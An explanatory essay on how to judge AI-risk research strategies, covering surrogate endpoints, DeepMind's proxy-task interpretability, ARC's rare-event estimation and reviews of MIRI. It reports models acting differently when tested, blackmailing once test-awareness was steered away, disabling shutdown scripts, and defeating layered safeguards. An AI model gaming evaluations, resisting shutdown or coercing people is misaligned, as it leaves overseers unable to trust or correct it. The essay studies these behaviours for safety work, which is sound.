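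Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. His criterion can be written in simplified form as

*P*(*Y* | *S*, *W*) = *P*(*Y* | *S*)

where *W* is the treatment, *S* is the surrogate and *Y* is the true outcome. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient received should add nothing to the prediction. The treatment must therefore affect the outcome only through the surrogate. A drug that shrinks tumours but has deadly side effects fails the test, because patients with equally small tumours have a worse chance of survival if they took it.

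A surrogate that is valid for one treatment may be useless for another. Prentice gives the example of blood pressure, which may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a test for deception might be a fair way to compare two methods of making AI models more honest, but it would be a bad way to judge a method that mainly teaches models to recognise the test.

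Economists often combine several early results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use one set of data to measure how a policy changes the early results, and another to learn how those results predict the final outcome. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. If past records show that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.4-point higher graduation rate, and each extra point in reading with a 0.5-point higher rate, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5, or 3 percentage points. (The numbers are invented.)

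This works under three assumptions. The people who received the policy must be comparable with those who did not, once the analysts adjust for known differences. The final outcome must not depend on the policy once the early results are taken into account, which is known as Prentice's criterion. The early results must also predict the final outcome in the same way in both sets of data. Smaller classes might break the second assumption by improving social skills that affect later earnings but do not show up in test scores.

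Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California for which they already had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and estimated them from its first 18 months, using data from three other sites to learn how early results predicted later ones. The estimates were close to the long-term effects measured directly, and more precise. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar check on a company's revenue. With more than a month of data, the method gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. But choosing a policy based only on revenue in the first few months did not detectably improve on what the company was already doing.

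An early gain can even be followed by a loss, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change might make people use a product more at first but reduce the number who stay.

All these checks need past cases in which someone observed the treatment, the early signs and the final outcome together. Athey and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test Prentice's criterion without such cases. They hope researchers will build a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in many studies. AI risk has no such surrogates yet, because nobody has observed a final outcome. The third assumption is also doubtful, because the early results come from much weaker systems.

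The number of mosquito nets a charity distributes is a reasonable proxy for its effect on malaria, although *Feedback from where?* also criticised charities for counting nets rather than the fall in malaria. Randomised trials have measured how well nets prevent the disease, but there is no comparable trial of how much AI risk falls when a hundred people take a course.

Organisations can test the earlier steps of a strategy before its outcome is known. They can check whether a method that works on a small model also works on a much larger one, or whether trainees still work in the field three years later. Interpretability teams can use proxy tasks, which are tests on present systems that should predict success on the real problem. Each successful check removes one way the strategy could fail, but organisations still have to argue that results on present systems will hold for dangerous ones.

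### How much a good sign is worth

Even an unvalidated sign is some evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose a director thinks there is a 30% chance that the strategy is sound, meaning that the work really would reduce the risk. A certain sign, such as a company adopting one of the organisation's techniques, would appear 60% of the time if the strategy was sound and 40% of the time if it was not. After seeing the sign, the director should believe the strategy is sound with probability

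(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 39%

The sign multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five independent signs of the same strength would multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise the probability from 30% to about 76%.

But suppose all five signs have the same cause. A famous researcher praises the organisation, and this brings citations, job applicants, a company's interest and an invitation to advise a government. The signs would then appear together or not at all, so all five would provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability should be 39%.

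The director will rarely know which case applies. If the two cases are equally likely beforehand, seeing all five signs should raise the probability to only about 41%. Even under a sound strategy, five independent signs would all appear just 8% of the time, so a common cause is by far the likelier explanation when they do. Kahneman and Klein warn that people become too confident when evidence is both weak and redundant, because their confidence depends more on how well the evidence fits together than on how good it is.

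Missing signs also affect the probability. If the director looked for five independent signs and found three, the two missing signs would cancel two of the three found, leaving the probability at 39%. A report to donors that mentioned only the three signs found would suggest 59%.

The 60% and 40% are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures without past cases. But a director can still ask how often a sign would appear if the work were useless. In a fast-growing field, useless work would probably be cited almost as often as useful work, so citations should hardly change anyone's mind. An AI company would be much less likely to delay a profitable product because of the organisation's results if those results were worthless, so such a delay would be stronger evidence.

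### Lakatos's test and Feyerabend's objection

Successful predictions are another kind of early evidence. Around 1970 the philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme by how it changes over time. He described a programme as a *hard core* of assumptions that its members refuse to give up, surrounded by a *protective belt* of lesser assumptions that they adjust when results go against them. Every programme needs such adjustments. Lakatos called a programme *progressive* if its adjustments lead to predictions of new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and *degenerating* if they only explain away what people already know.

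Astronomy provides an example of each. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. He calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody could confirm that it existed. In 1915, Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity. Both repairs were reasonable when Le Verrier made them, and astronomers could tell which was right only by looking for the planets.

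Suppose an AI-risk group holds that training AI systems on long tasks will give them hidden goals. If the group finds none in its first experiments, it may say that present models are too weak. This repair is progressive if the group also predicts how capable a model must be and in which test the goals will appear, and later finds them there. If the group gives the same excuse for each new generation of models, its programme is degenerating. The same standard could help with results that optimists and pessimists can both easily explain, such as the August study of automated researchers, because only those who predicted the results would get credit.

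However, Lakatos's test applies to theories, and a strategy needs more than a true theory. A group might correctly predict every new way AI systems misbehave and still have no method for preventing it.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that the test sets no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme, which can still recover. Atomism and the idea that the Earth moves both revived after most scholars had rejected them for many centuries. If it is reasonable to give a struggling programme ten years, Feyerabend saw no reason to refuse it an eleventh. Lakatos conceded that people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record, but he thought journals and funders could rationally refuse to support it. Feyerabend concluded that a standard that lets people carry on whatever happens gives them no real guidance.

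An organisation can use its own circumstances to set a deadline for a research programme. Its money will run out, its staff could be working on something else, and advanced AI may arrive before a struggling programme recovers. A director can therefore end a programme without claiming that anyone has refuted it.

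## Interpretability at Google DeepMind and theory at the Alignment Research Center

Two research groups set out to understand how AI models compute their answers, and both expected the work to take years. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up its original aim in 2025 and now judges projects by whether they solve problems on current models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has continued to work on theory. ARC had a reputation for being unusually abstract even among AI safety groups, according to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of two weeks there.

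### What DeepMind's team was trying to do

A language model contains billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training it. The model processes a prompt by simple arithmetic with these parameters, which produces intermediate results called *activations*. Researchers can read every parameter and activation, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean.

In an interview that Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, explained one way to find where a model stores a fact, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. Researchers ask the model which sport Jordan played, then ask the same about Babe Ruth, a baseball player. Next they repeat the question about Ruth, but replace the activations in one part of the model with those from the question about Jordan. If the answer changes to basketball, that part probably holds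 the fact. Neuroscientists cannot do this experiment because they cannot rerun a human brain under exactly the same conditions.

The team had hoped to extend such explanations to a whole network, which it called reverse-engineering. With a complete explanation, a developer could look for deception directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. By the time of the interview, Nanda thought this probably wouldn't happen, because competition would push companies to release very capable systems before anyone understood them that well. He had once thought interpretability had a low chance of an enormous benefit, but now saw a high chance of a medium-sized one. The change need not lower the expected value, since a 5% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points is worth the same as a 50% chance of cutting it by 1 point.

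Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its new approach in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team planned to choose problems that matter for safety, measure progress on current models and try simple methods first. It urged other interpretability researchers to do the same.

### The results from sparse autoencoders

The team had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them by rewriting a list of activations *x* as a sum of a few "features":

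*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and each *f* is its strength in the present case. Training pushes most strengths to zero while keeping the sum close to *x*. Ideally, each pattern that remains corresponds to a concept people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

This gave the team two convenient scores, the size of the error and the number of features in use. The team found designs that reduced the error for a given number of features, but couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before people could trust the explanation, and the error showed no sign of disappearing. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that inspired much of this work, the team learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation interpretable.

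The team learned more by trying to use the autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the raw activations. This was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. Google DeepMind gave no figures for either result in its announcement, so it is hard to judge how large the failures were. It did mention one counterexample, where other researchers found autoencoders better for detecting personal information, though not when all the text was in English.

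Autoencoders were more useful for finding things nobody was looking for. Two researchers supervised by the team were studying why models make up facts when they found features that seemed to show whether the model had information about a person or thing in the prompt. By changing the strength of these features, they could make a model give a made-up answer to a question it would otherwise have declined, or answer "I don't know" to an easy one.

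The team concluded that autoencoders are a powerful tool for discovery, but that researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a dataset for it. The team gave the method lower priority because its benefits did not justify the resources the field was putting into it.

These results are good evidence against using the autoencoder's error as a measure of progress. They are weaker evidence against reverse-engineering in general, because the team says it cannot rule out that another method might succeed. But reverse-engineering faces other difficulties too. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which can mislead researchers about what the disabled part did. Newer systems also reason at length and use outside tools, so there is far more computation to explain.

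### A proxy task from choice to verdict

The team's more focused projects start with a theory of change. Researchers use it to pick an intermediate goal, which the team calls a North Star. They then choose a proxy task on a current model that should show progress towards that goal. They check a proposed task by asking whether success would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

The main example comes from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Developers want to know whether future models are aligned, but a model may behave well only because it recognises that someone is testing it. The North Star is therefore to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to find a current model that does so and suppress that behaviour.

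Anthropic had such a model in 2025. On its existing alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time, an unexpected improvement. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action in order to pass them. Lindsey's team responded with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. In simplified form,

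*v* = *a*(test) − *a*(real use)

*h*′ = *h* − *kv*

where *a*(test) and *a*(real use) are the activations from two contrasting prompts, *h* is the model's activations during an alignment test, and *k* sets the strength of the change. The subtraction weakens whatever represents "this is a test". With it in place, the rate of misbehaviour was about 8%.

That figure could be too low, because the vector only partly removed the model's awareness of the test. It could also be too high, because if the vector contained something related to misbehaviour, subtracting it might have caused the bad actions it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's team doubts that this happened, but thinks researchers have to check for it. They should therefore choose a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, and only then measure misbehaviour. If they kept trying vectors until misbehaviour rose, they might eventually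 find one that raised it even in a well-behaved model.

Lindsey's team had a related difficulty. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but did not make it blackmail anyone. Either the model still recognised the test without saying so, or the vectors that did lead to blackmail had a side effect.

The verdict was that steering worked well enough to help with a safety check before release. It needed only one pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although DeepMind's team would have predicted in 2024 that sparse autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. But this result covers one behaviour in one model, and the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Each new generation of models can provide another test.

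Lindsey's team began this work without a proxy task. It wondered what would happen if it steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and noticed that the model blackmailed more. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not very helpful before then. In another project, his group spent a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern of activations that seemed to represent the model's usual character as an assistant. DeepMind's team thinks working this way suits a group with unusually good judgement and early access to new models, but its best example is still better evidence for proxy tasks as a final check than as a way to choose research.

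The team recommends a time limit for projects that begin with curiosity, and tries to keep to two weeks in its own work. By the end of that time, researchers should look for a task on which their idea makes a measurable difference. If they can't find one, they may set one more time limit or move on.

### Simple methods first

DeepMind's team also investigated why a model might resist being shut down. The team gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned the model that it would be shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being told to allow the shutdown. This looked like the self-preservation that many safety researchers fear.

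The researchers started by reading the model's written reasoning. The model seemed confused because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They tested this explanation by adding to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. They stopped there because they did not need more elaborate tools.

The change to the prompt was stronger evidence than the model's reasoning. Nanda told Wiblin about a study in which models gave inconsistent answers when researchers reversed the order of two chemical elements in a question. The models gave plausible reasons each time and never mentioned the order. The explanation for Gemini may not apply to every model, since Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

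### Objections to proxy tasks

A task that is easy to measure may stop reflecting the real problem. The team gives the example of a lie detector that only picks up a model writing something like "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a badly designed test but miss a model that lies strategically. The team's answer is to keep trying to break its own tests, use new kinds of data and replace any task that no longer tracks the North Star. This should catch many faults, but researchers have no examples of lies by a dangerous model, so they cannot validate the task against the final outcome, as medical researchers sometimes can with a surrogate endpoint.

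Proxy tasks may also favour methods that produce little understanding. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of work, and rewriting the prompt may give a better score with less. If projects are judged only by their scores, the ones that score well will survive, even if nobody learns how the model works.

Google DeepMind replies that a task can test understanding directly. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. The team thinks this was great work but an imperfect proxy. A small fraction of the documents in the investigators' dataset were obviously suspicious, so some investigators could succeed with what amounted to a sophisticated text search. It is unclear whether that would work on a model whose hidden goal arose naturally.

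Another objection is that understanding may be of little use until it is nearly complete. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that if researchers understood 90% of what a model was doing, the deception could be in the other 10%. Nanda agrees that interpretability cannot rule out deception. He wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses.

Combining safeguards works better when they fail for different reasons. Three safeguards that each miss 30% of deceptive models together miss only 2.7% if they fail independently, but still miss 30% if the same models get past all three. A model that recognises tests could defeat several safeguards at once, so partial understanding is most useful where it fails in different ways from the other methods.

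Some people think the approach discourages important discoveries. A commenter on the announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. But they think many researchers already prefer such work because it is intellectually satisfying, so an additional researcher will probably do more good on a practical problem.

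That argument depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work. The team believes most of the field favours curiosity-driven science, but finds it hard to tell how many people are still trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

The advice also depends on timelines. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives particular weight to the chance that AGI arrives in two to five years. If AGI comes soon, the team expects the first dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. People who expect a very different kind of AI have less reason to study present models, although much existing interpretability research might not apply to that kind of AI either. The team would still want frequent feedback if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks researchers make faster progress when they can test their work as they go.

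### What ARC is trying to prove

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, after two years as head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20 to 30% chance that existing safety methods break down before AI broadly surpasses people. Developers train models by penalising bad behaviour they can see, which may teach a model to avoid getting caught. Once models are capable enough, people might not recognise a malicious action even if someone pointed it out. ARC's programme is a backup for that situation.

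Suppose *x* is a situation chosen at random from those a model *M* will face, and *C* is a function that equals 1 if the model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A developer wants to know the average value of *C*(*M*(*x*)), which is the probability of catastrophe each time someone uses the model.

The ordinary method is *sampling*, which means running the model many times and counting the catastrophes. It works badly for rare events. If a model causes a catastrophe once in ten million uses, a million test runs will include none about 90% of the time. A million clean runs would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about three in a million, or 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. If the model can distinguish tests from real use, it may behave differently in each, so even that limit may not hold in real use.

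ARC wants to calculate the probability from the model's internal structure. For example, suppose a single artificial neuron receives a number *z* and outputs *z* if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If *z* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawing 10,000 values of *z* gives an estimate of the average output with a typical error of about 1.5%. But the exact average can be calculated without drawing any values. It is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. In a larger network, mathematicians can try to work out how the averages and spreads in one layer determine those in the next, and so predict the final output without running the network. This becomes difficult because the neurons depend on one another and the approximations can get worse from layer to layer.

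People would not have to read the resulting explanation. *Competing with sampling* (2025), a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the goal as an algorithm that takes an explanation of the model as input and calculates the average from it. The post also introduces the *matching sampling principle*. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents the principle as a conjecture that a method based on a system's structure can estimate anything at least as well as random sampling can, using no more computation.

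The programme depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. If a coin lands the same way up a thousand times in a row, there is almost certainly a reason. Christiano gives the example of a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when someone expected 1%. He says people have eventually found the explanation in essentially every such case in mathematics and physics, and he thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

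The second bet is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. Developers find complex behaviours automatically by adjusting a model's parameters until it performs well. ARC hopes a similar search can find the explanations, though Christiano puts the chance of this below 50%.

If both bets succeed, a developer could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train it until the estimate was acceptably small. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out this plan and some of what it still needs. Someone must define *C* precisely enough for a computer to score outputs or states of the world. The estimate must also stay accurate while developers train against it, because otherwise training could produce a model that gets a low estimate but is still dangerous. The lie detector has the same problem, but ARC hopes to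 deal with it mathematically.

### What ARC counts as progress

In ARC's earlier experiments on small language models, methods that used a model's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than ordinary sampling did, but no better than a direct search for inputs that trigger those outputs. In 2025, ARC adopted the more specific goal of outperforming sampling, and it has since worked mostly on simpler networks.

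The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) main result so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks of stacked layers, and "random" means untrained. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside critique, treats the paper as the agenda's one concrete result. According to its website, ARC has also developed fairly general methods for a related class of mathematical problems and launched a public contest with AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks.

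| Problem | State of ARC's work in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Wide networks with random parameters | Estimates more efficient than sampling |
| Very deep or narrow random networks | Unknown whether the method can match sampling |
| Trained networks | Preliminary results with two layers; a key challenge beyond that |
| Networks with real-world inputs | A key challenge |

The result shows that calculation can beat sampling when the parameters follow a known random pattern. It does not test ARC's second bet, because an untrained network has no learned behaviour to explain. For trained networks, ARC expects to need a record of how training changed the parameters. Researchers have yet to explain networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters in ARC's *AlgZoo* collection, published in January 2026, and the largest models have trillions of parameters.

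DeepMind's interpretability team holds projects on toy models to a higher standard because they may reveal quirks that do not carry over to advanced systems. ARC's random networks would be a poor place to look for useful results by that standard. Christiano has the opposite worry, that methods that work on present models will fail on more capable ones for reasons that more testing cannot fix. ARC can start with random networks because it wants a general method, and a method that fails on the simplest case has little chance on a harder one. However, success on the simplest case is only weak evidence that the method will work on a real model.

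The New York Times profiled ARC in November 2026. According to Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of the article, ARC had only eight employees. One of them, the physicist Mike Winer, had spent months testing his ideas on simplified networks and was stuck on a conjecture. He asked ChatGPT to prove or refute it, and worked on other things for more than two hours while it tried. He was also supervising eight AI research agents. Newmoney's *AI*, a Greek account of the same article, reports that the researchers still had no complete solution. Christiano is hiring someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible, which could let a small group finish in time a programme that would once have taken decades.

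Winer puts the chance that people lose control of powerful AI within five years at about 50%, the chance that most people die as a result at 22%, and the chance that ARC helps prevent the catastrophe at 1%. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years will reduce the risk by a couple of per cent of its present size, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

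That is a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or one catastrophe prevented in 250 attempts. Multiplying Christiano's 10% by a 25% chance that existing methods break down gives a 2.5% chance that the backup is both needed and ready, if the two are independent. The benefit would be smaller if success removed only part of the risk, or if someone else would have found the same solution. Christiano, who made the 10% estimate, also runs the organisation and is asking others to join it.

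In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives one of the main arguments against such a project. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work for very advanced AI, but that people lose control anyway because developers apply them badly. ARC's mathematics would then matter less than getting companies to apply existing methods well. DeepMind's team would be better placed to help with that, because it already works on problems that developers face and can use the company's models and training data.

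### What would show that either group had chosen wrongly

The clearest evidence against DeepMind's new approach would be methods that repeatedly succeed on proxy tasks but fail on the next generation of models. If steering revealed hidden misbehaviour in Sonnet 4.5 but not in its successors, and other methods failed in the same way, success on proxy tasks would be a poor predictor of whether a method works on later models. The team could check this by rerunning its best methods on each new model and publishing the failures as well as the successes.

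It would also be a bad sign if researchers without training in interpretability did equally well on the same tasks. The shutdown investigation is already some evidence of this, since Nanda says that people outside a large company could have done it. The team should expect a few cases like this if it tries simple methods first, but if nearly every project were like this, its staff would be making little use of their special skills.

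A third possibility is that someone who kept trying to reverse-engineer whole models produces a method that beats the simple ones on the team's own tasks. The team says it would welcome such a method. That success would suggest that the team gave up the ambitious aim too soon, unless it depended on something nobody could have foreseen in 2025.

Someone might prove that, for a particular computation, no method based on its structure can estimate its average as well as sampling can. That would disprove ARC's matching sampling principle in its general form, although a weaker version might still hold for the networks that training produces.

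Measurements on trained networks could show that the second bet is failing. Suppose explaining a network with 1,000 parameters took 10 times as much computation as training it, and explaining one with 10,000 parameters took 1,000 times as much. ARC's method would be unworkable for models with trillions of parameters, even if every explanation it found was correct. If the ratio stayed near 10 as the networks grew, the bet would look much better.

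If existing methods turn out to work for superhuman AI, ARC's backup will have been unnecessary, but that alone would not show that ARC was wrong to pursue it.

Christiano thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months, that is, during 2027. He has not said which result would convince him. Another theorem about random networks should not count for much, because ARC already has one. A stronger test would be whether ARC can match sampling on trained networks with more than two layers, using compute that does not grow much faster than the compute needed to train them.

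## How outside reviewers have judged this kind of research

Donors may want a second opinion on estimates like Christiano's. MIRI has an unusually full record of outside review. Holden Karnofsky assessed it alone in 2012, and in 2016 he helped lead a much larger assessment at Open Philanthropy. Enough time has passed to compare some of the assessments' conclusions with what has happened since.

In 2012 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and people kept asking about it at GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. Karnofsky, then GiveWell's co-executive director, answered in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that donors would probably do more for the institute's mission by withholding their money.

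### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

The institute expected that someone would eventually build AI far more intelligent than people, and that this AI would pursue a *utility function*, a formula that ranks possible outcomes. The institute wanted to learn before then how to write a "Friendly" utility function, one that people would be glad to see an AI pursue.

Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from a system built this way above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the argument for its safety and found no fault. He put it so high because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before the world's future depended on it. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where, after decades of practice, researchers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that rest on a faulty definition of security.

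Karnofsky also accused the institute of ignoring the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Almost all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected that advanced AI could too, and that people could use it to work out how to build safe agents. The institute was encouraging people to build agents directly. He thought its work would most likely have no effect, but that if it had one, it would increase the risk.

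His remaining objection was that the institute's picture of the future was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. Less advanced AI might change the world so much that earlier theory became useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet existed. Or good behaviour might come with ability, because programmers tend to call a system intelligent only when it does what they want.

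Karnofsky criticised the organisation as well as its argument. Under the heading "resistance to feedback loops", he complained that it had set itself almost no goals that anyone could hold it to, and had passed up chances to test its abilities on something with a visible result, such as seeking endorsements from impressive people or developing a harmless invention that customers would pay for. Its controls were also poor. In 2009 someone stole about $119,000 from it, when its budget for the year was $541,000.

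He said he would change his mind if the institute won better endorsements or achieved something impressive, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies. The institute could have met these conditions within a few years, but meeting them would not have shown directly whether its theory would make AI safer.

### The institute's replies, and what became of tools

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director six months earlier, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or, if wrong, had not been clearly answered in writing. He accepted most of the criticism of the organisation. Since September 2011, he wrote, it had adopted a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports, and several people now checked the bank accounts. Much of this came directly from a beginner's guide to running a nonprofit, and he did not think a lack of money had kept the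 organisation from doing it sooner.

Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended the argument itself. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard to build, and said the institute had been telling people so for years. Yudkowsky argued that tools had hidden dangers too, so people would need the same kind of specialist to make them safe. Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent. He also denied that the institute was relying on one detailed forecast, and said it wanted to train experts who could tell, as AI developed, which research still mattered.

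People can now check part of the dispute about tools. The first widely used general-purpose AI systems were chatbots, which were close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool because they wrote answers and a person decided what to do with them. Companies then connected the same models to software that let them act. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write code, do research and use other computer systems without continuous human supervision. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked this way.

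Karnofsky was right that developers could build systems that advise without acting, but Muehlhauser was right that some developers would also build systems that act. Karnofsky had considered this possibility and replied that programmers who rushed to build agents would not wait for a theory of Friendliness either. His reply has held up well. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on warnings before the attack.

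Today's AI does not closely match the institute's picture either. Developers train agents on examples and feedback instead of writing a utility function for them, and nobody can read an agent's goals from the trained network. Karnofsky's suggestion that good behaviour might come with ability was partly right, because companies train models to give answers that people approve of. But such training may also produce the hidden misbehaviour that ARC is preparing for.

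### Why Karnofsky came to give feedback less weight

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had become an advocate of work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016), he wrote that he had once been pessimistic about any project without a good feedback loop, but now saw a reasonable degree of hope for some that relied mainly on reasoning.

*Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Holden Karnofsky's longer account for Open Philanthropy, explains how his view changed. In 2012 he gave great weight to the institute's lack of support from computer scientists. He assumed that any important subject has its experts, and that these experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on machine learning and found that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk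 without having concrete reasons to dismiss it.

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which made a case similar to MIRI's. Karnofsky would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention, and he saw no AI researcher reject it on the ground that advanced AI would be a tool. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. Learning more about deep learning, the method of training large neural networks behind today's AI, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools and that their workings would be hard to inspect.

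This is a good example of someone changing his mind because a prediction failed. But the prediction was about people, so its failure showed only that the experts had no secret refutation of MIRI, not that MIRI was right.

Karnofsky's reasons for caring less about feedback came mostly from history. He and his colleagues had looked at 100 claimed successes of philanthropy, and many had happened roughly as the donors planned, with little trial and error. He was impressed by Bell Labs and Xerox PARC, company laboratories that made long-term bets under little competitive pressure, and by Jeremy Bentham, who argued from simple principles for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women long before most people agreed. He knew that successes are more likely to be remembered than failures, but he thought this could not explain everything, because a few foundations and scientists had succeeded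 repeatedly.

These examples support AI-risk research less than they appear to. Engineers at Bell Labs could not know which inventions would prove important, but they could soon find out whether a circuit worked. A mathematician at MIRI can check a proof but has no AI of the relevant kind to test the theorem on. The Bentham example also leaves out the philosophers who reasoned as confidently as he did and were wrong, and nobody has counted them.

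Karnofsky was not certain he had been right to change his mind. He still thought feedback loops were powerful and that people concerned with AI risk undervalued them. He also wrote that his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor in this. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI that year.

### Open Philanthropy's review of five papers

When Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI, MIRI had spent three years mainly on agent foundations, its mathematical research on idealised reasoning. Open Philanthropy put great effort into evaluating this work and found it unusually hard. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and preferred papers by newer staff, partly to see what an extra employee might contribute. This also reduced a conflict of interest, because Paul Christiano, an Open Philanthropy adviser, might have worked on some of the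 older papers.

Four of the results concerned *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about facts that follow from what someone already knows but take too long to work out. For example, it seems reasonable for someone who hasn't computed the trillionth digit of π to give a 10% chance that it is a 7, although the answer is fixed. MIRI wanted a general theory of such probabilities. The other paper was about how a computer system could reason reliably about computations like its own.

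Christiano and three other technical advisers, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each paper. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as reviewers. The fifth result, a method called logical induction, was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a staff member, reviewed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research agenda as a whole. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

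The advisers tried to judge whether solving MIRI's research problems would reduce the risk from AI and how much progress MIRI had made on them. They generally did not think the solutions would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Most reviewers judged the progress in the papers to be technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was the paper on self-reasoning, which its reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. One summary of the advisers' discussion compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student would produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

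Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It recommended $500,000 for one year instead, despite "strong reservations". Its staff thought that they might be wrong about the research, that MIRI would attract people to the field who thought differently from everyone else, and that MIRI deserved credit for explaining the alignment problem early. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's staff for the time they had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they could have argued for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

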